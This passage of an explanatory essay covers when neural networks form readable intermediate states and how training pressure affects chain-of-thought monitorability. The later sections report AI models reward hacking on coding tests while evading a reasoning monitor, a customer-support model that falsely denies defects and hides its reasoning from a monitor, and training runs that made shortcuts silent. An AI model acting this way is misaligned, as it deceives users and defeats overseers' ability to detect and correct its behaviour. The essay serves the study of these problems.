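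Random variation can also look like a loss of readability. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, monitorability seemed to fall late in training, but the model had mostly stopped showing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to detect. They now use 60% of the samples to select questions where the intervention has a clear effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Splitting the samples this way would also help with swaps, because choosing the pairs with the largest effects and scoring them on the same runs would exaggerate the success rate.

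Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, applied a test of this kind to the written reasoning of Ouro, a looped model. They put the correct answer in the prompt as the user's guess and told the model to hide the guess's influence. With eight loops instead of the usual four, the 1.4-billion-parameter version's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but it stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. They also found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although differences in training make that comparison less reliable.

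## When readable states arise, and what makes them disappear

The same architecture can pass these tests on one task and fail them on another, because the design only provides places for intermediate results, and training determines what goes there. Five conditions seem to make a readable state more likely:

- The network can't solve the task without the intermediate result.
- The state passes through a narrow or discrete channel.
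- The training data vary the parts of the problem independently.
- The network is sparse or restricted in some other way.
- The state begins as human language.

Each has some evidence behind it, and each has counterexamples.

### The task requires the intermediate result

If any network must work out who has the ball to answer "garden", then a network that answers reliably must represent the holder somewhere, and training on answers alone will push it to do so. Korbak and colleagues apply this reasoning to the chain of thought and distinguish two reasons a model might write a step down. The task may require more serial computation than the model can do without writing, or the model may simply tend to write its steps down. They consider the tendency less robust because a penalty on length could weaken it and a model with information about the monitor could override it. They add that existing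 tests of faithfulness don't distinguish between the two reasons.

Coconut fits this pattern. It needed some of its latent vectors for arithmetic, where they held recognisable steps, but not for logic puzzles. The arithmetic task with a modulus of 50 is the counterexample, because some looped models solved it even though most of the intermediate values were hard to read. A network may not need to represent every step that a person would have to write down.

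Whether a step is necessary also depends on the model, so anyone who relies on necessity has to test it again for each new model. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally, and draganover documents a link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning that suggests this is already happening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they anticipated.

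### The channel is narrow or discrete

A narrow channel forces the network to select what to pass on. A discrete channel also removes the small numerical differences that caused leakage in concept bottleneck models. *Compositional Attention* (2021) cites work in which modular systems with a bottleneck divided a computation efficiently and often generalised better. The graph network with a fixed set of states is the best supporting example because its designers could list every state and prove the network correct. But it was also trained on hints that specified what the states should mean.

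Without such labels, a narrow channel doesn't reliably produce meaningful states. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. One variant, the β-VAE, adds a penalty that limits how much information the numbers can carry, in the hope that each number will represent one property, such as size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared this method with five others and found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

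Restricting a channel that people can already read may make it worse for monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words. A second model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

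| Questions | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The changes are small, but all of them are declines. A model under pressure to be brief keeps the information it needs for the answer and may omit information that a monitor needs.

### The data vary the parts independently

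If every large shape in the training images is red, a network doesn't need to represent size and colour separately. Locatello and colleagues proved that even independent variation in size and colour isn't enough to make a network separate them.

Let $z_1, \dots, z_d$ be two or more independent properties, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$:

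$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

For example, let $z_1$ be the position of a shape and $z_2$ its size, each following a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These two numbers are also independent and standard normal. They determine the position and the size, so a network can reconstruct the image equally well from either pair. But moving the shape changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$, and neither has a simple name. Nothing in the images favours one pair over the other. The normal distribution keeps the example simple, but the proof also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as the uniform distribution.

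Separating the properties therefore requires something besides the data, such as labels or a suitable architecture. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. They could not identify the models that separated the properties well without knowing the true properties, even when they reused settings that had worked on another set. A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of separation don't always pick out the same models. So an engineer who tries to get named properties without labels may be unable to tell whether it has worked.

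In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn many tasks, each built from a shared set of modules. They proved that, under additional conditions, a network can recover the modules from demonstrations without learning an exponential number of combinations. Even 20 modules have more than a million possible combinations. In their experiments, networks trained under those conditions found modular solutions that worked on new combinations.

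However, the proof recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation, so each learned module may be a mixture of several true ones, an ambiguity like the one between $z$ and $u$. The model can still solve new tasks, but someone who wants to name the modules would have to separate them first. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for a stronger result for language models that learn from written reasoning, in which each recovered module matches one true module and only has to be named. The result assumes that the reasoning was produced in a particular way, which may not be true of real training data.

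### Whether ordinary networks form reusable parts

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules in networks not designed to be modular. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask had to preserve one chosen function, such as addition, while keeping as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the network's module for that function.

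The first of the two properties they checked for was specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights. Networks that could both add and multiply showed some specialisation. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network had only its addition weights left and received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers.

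To test whether networks reuse computation, researchers trained them to compute two separate sums, $a + b$ and $c + d$, both modulo 100. One adder would be enough for both. The researchers then removed every weight needed for the first sum.

| Network | Weights removed | First sum right | Second sum right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | None | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward | Those needed for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
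| LSTM | None | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those needed for the first sum | 2% | 100% |

The second sum was barely affected, so the networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that using one adder for both sums is hard because the network would first have to move both pairs of numbers to the same place, and ordinary networks don't tend to separate moving information from transforming it.

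Anyone inspecting such a network would have to find and check each copy of the adder separately, because proving one correct would not show that the other is. In a more complex task, turning text commands into actions, networks even learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands, although these follow the same rules as the rest.

### The network is sparse or otherwise restricted

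If networks don't separate functions by themselves, a designer can limit the connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests this on functions of the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1) + \psi_2(x_2)]$. The bell curve $e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$ is one of these, since it adds two squares and then applies an exponential. In a network with a separate block for each input, each block's output was a quadratic function of its input, even though the blocks were given no labels for their outputs. This worked because the researchers already knew how the problem divides.

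Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a restriction that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that spreading a concept over many neurons becomes difficult.

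They compared the sparse models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

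The circuit for quotation marks works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

The whole circuit has only nine connections. Both neurons' values count as exposed states.

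Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.25 among eight tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the circuit should misclassify long nested lists as flat. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists and the model did fail on them, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the examples that suggested it. Longer lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail.

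*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

For a network of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but if only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned mappings between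 the two at every layer, but the results are preliminary.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron or channel has a single meaning either. Some neurons and channels in these circuits also responded to other things when the researchers checked them on ordinary code. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day's work each, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple.

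Other restrictions can make a network harder to train. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), a non-modular network beat a standard modular one on a task built from sine waves. The paper's method did better than both, but it first set up each module to respond to one component of the problem.

### The state begins as human language

The other conditions make a network more likely to form separate states. Human language also provides their meanings in advance, so whether a state counts as natural-language-rooted depends partly on its origin in pretraining. For example, Korbak and colleagues report that models planning to exploit a flaw have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

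Such openness is more useful if a model can't easily turn it off. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) introduced a test of this control and found little of it across frontier reasoning models. But the finding doesn't hold for every developer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, later scored higher on it than any current model.

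A state that starts as readable language can also become unreadable during training. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models drifted away from legible English when training rewarded only outcomes. Until recently, developers trained language models almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. They are now using more reinforcement learning on final answers, which doesn't reward legibility.

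### Penalising what the model writes

A model's reasoning can drift away from legibility when nobody rewards legibility, and penalizing the reasoning itself can also make a model's behaviour harder to read. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to keep the undesirable behaviour and make that behaviour less legible.

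Anwar and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write short programs that passed a visible set of tests and to evade a monitor reading its reasoning. They used a second, hidden set of tests to detect programs that had only been fitted to the visible ones. In the version they selected for study, the model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of this cheating. They chose this version because it hid so much of its cheating, so the figures show how bad the problem can get but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

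Google ran into the problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives the results:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
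- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as those features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of mentioned shortcuts would fall only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop would come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

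This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with less visible harm. During some of its reinforcement learning, it accidentally gave the reasoning to the models that graded answers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mistake affected 1.5% of the training samples. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

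Redwood Research mostly accepts this conclusion but describes a kind of damage the tests would miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected samples and got a lower grade each time, it could learn to leave out those remarks while the rest of its reasoning, and so its score, stayed the same. Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed something of this kind. The same review notes that Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for several models, including Opus 4.6.

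The two companies' results probably differ because the pressure differed in strength. Google penalized shortcuts directly, while the reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores OpenAI's graders gave.

Training can also change the reasoning when developers grade only the answer. The same weights usually produce both, so training the answer to look good can alter the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect. If developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the exploits that survive from one training run to the next will be those the monitor missed.

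A model can learn to hide its reasoning just from reading about a monitor. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a customer-support model was trained on invented documents. From these, the model first learned to conceal product defects, then read about a monitor that would have it shut down for reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning. After training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, up from 0.7%, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of the false denials.

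### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. Their method uses no monitor or labels. Earlier attempts to reward a model directly for being easy to monitor had produced limited and inconsistent gains.

For each prompt, the model produces $n$ pairs of a reasoning text $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that it gives to $o_i$ after the prompt and the text $z_k$, and let $\bar{p}_i$ be the average of $p_{i1}, \dots, p_{in}$. The reward for pair $i$ is

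$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \ln \frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the output's length. Suppose that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other texts. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would contain no clue to which output follows.

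A model could earn this reward with a private code, for instance by starting with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. A second term therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given prompt and reasoning text. Training also concentrates on the less informative texts, so that the model can't raise its average reward by improving texts that are already clear.

The table shows the effect on the model that cheated at programming. In the last column, the model instead received a reward for writing more, which made its reasoning about equally long.

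| | Before | After training | Reward for length only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Solved the problem properly | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Further tests showed that the model had mainly learned to write reasoning from which its earlier version would also have produced correct code. The code therefore depended on the written reasoning, as an exposed state requires.

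The customer-support model improved even more: false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length.

The method also helped undamaged models. One monitor read part of a model's reasoning about requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The evidence that the method made the final answer depend more on the reasoning is weaker, because the differences were small compared with their margins of error.

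These results show that pressure on the chain of thought doesn't have to make it less readable, but the experiments were fairly small. Anwar and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also ensures only that the text contains information about the output, not that a person or a monitor can understand it.

### Why correct labels create a different pressure

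Step supervision, like Google's penalty, trains a readable state directly. It need not cause the same harm, because the two differ in how the network can reduce its loss.

A network can learn from stories like Mary's, with a label for who holds the ball after each sentence. The label comes from the story, so it doesn't depend on how the network answers. When the label is "Mary" and the decoder gives it a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and the only way to reduce it is to make the state identify Mary more clearly.

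A penalty on suspicious reasoning does not compare the reasoning with a known correct value. Suppose an honest method earns a reward of 1 on 60% of problems, a shortcut does so on 90%, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The honest method then earns 0.6 on average, the openly described shortcut 0.4, and the silent shortcut 0.9. Training moves the model towards the silent shortcut because it earns the most, and the model can avoid the penalty without giving up the shortcut.

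Even with correct labels, the network can store the labelled value and compute its answer another way, as with unused latent tokens. The state is then accurate but irrelevant to the answer, and replacing it will reveal this because the answer won't change. Hidden shortcuts are harder to find because the researcher doesn't know what is missing from the text.

Many kinds of process supervision fall between these cases. Korbak and colleagues list training for valid reasoning steps alongside training for brevity, a certain style or the absence of offensive content. A grader can check a step in a calculation against the rules of arithmetic, which is similar to having a correct label for it. The other requirements concern only how the text looks. No one has correct labels for a model's reasons for acting, which a safety monitor most needs to know. Korbak and colleagues still don't rule out supervising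 the reasoning, because it might also make models reason more safely. They think a developer might reasonably choose to do so if it dramatically improved a model's alignment and only slightly reduced its monitorability.
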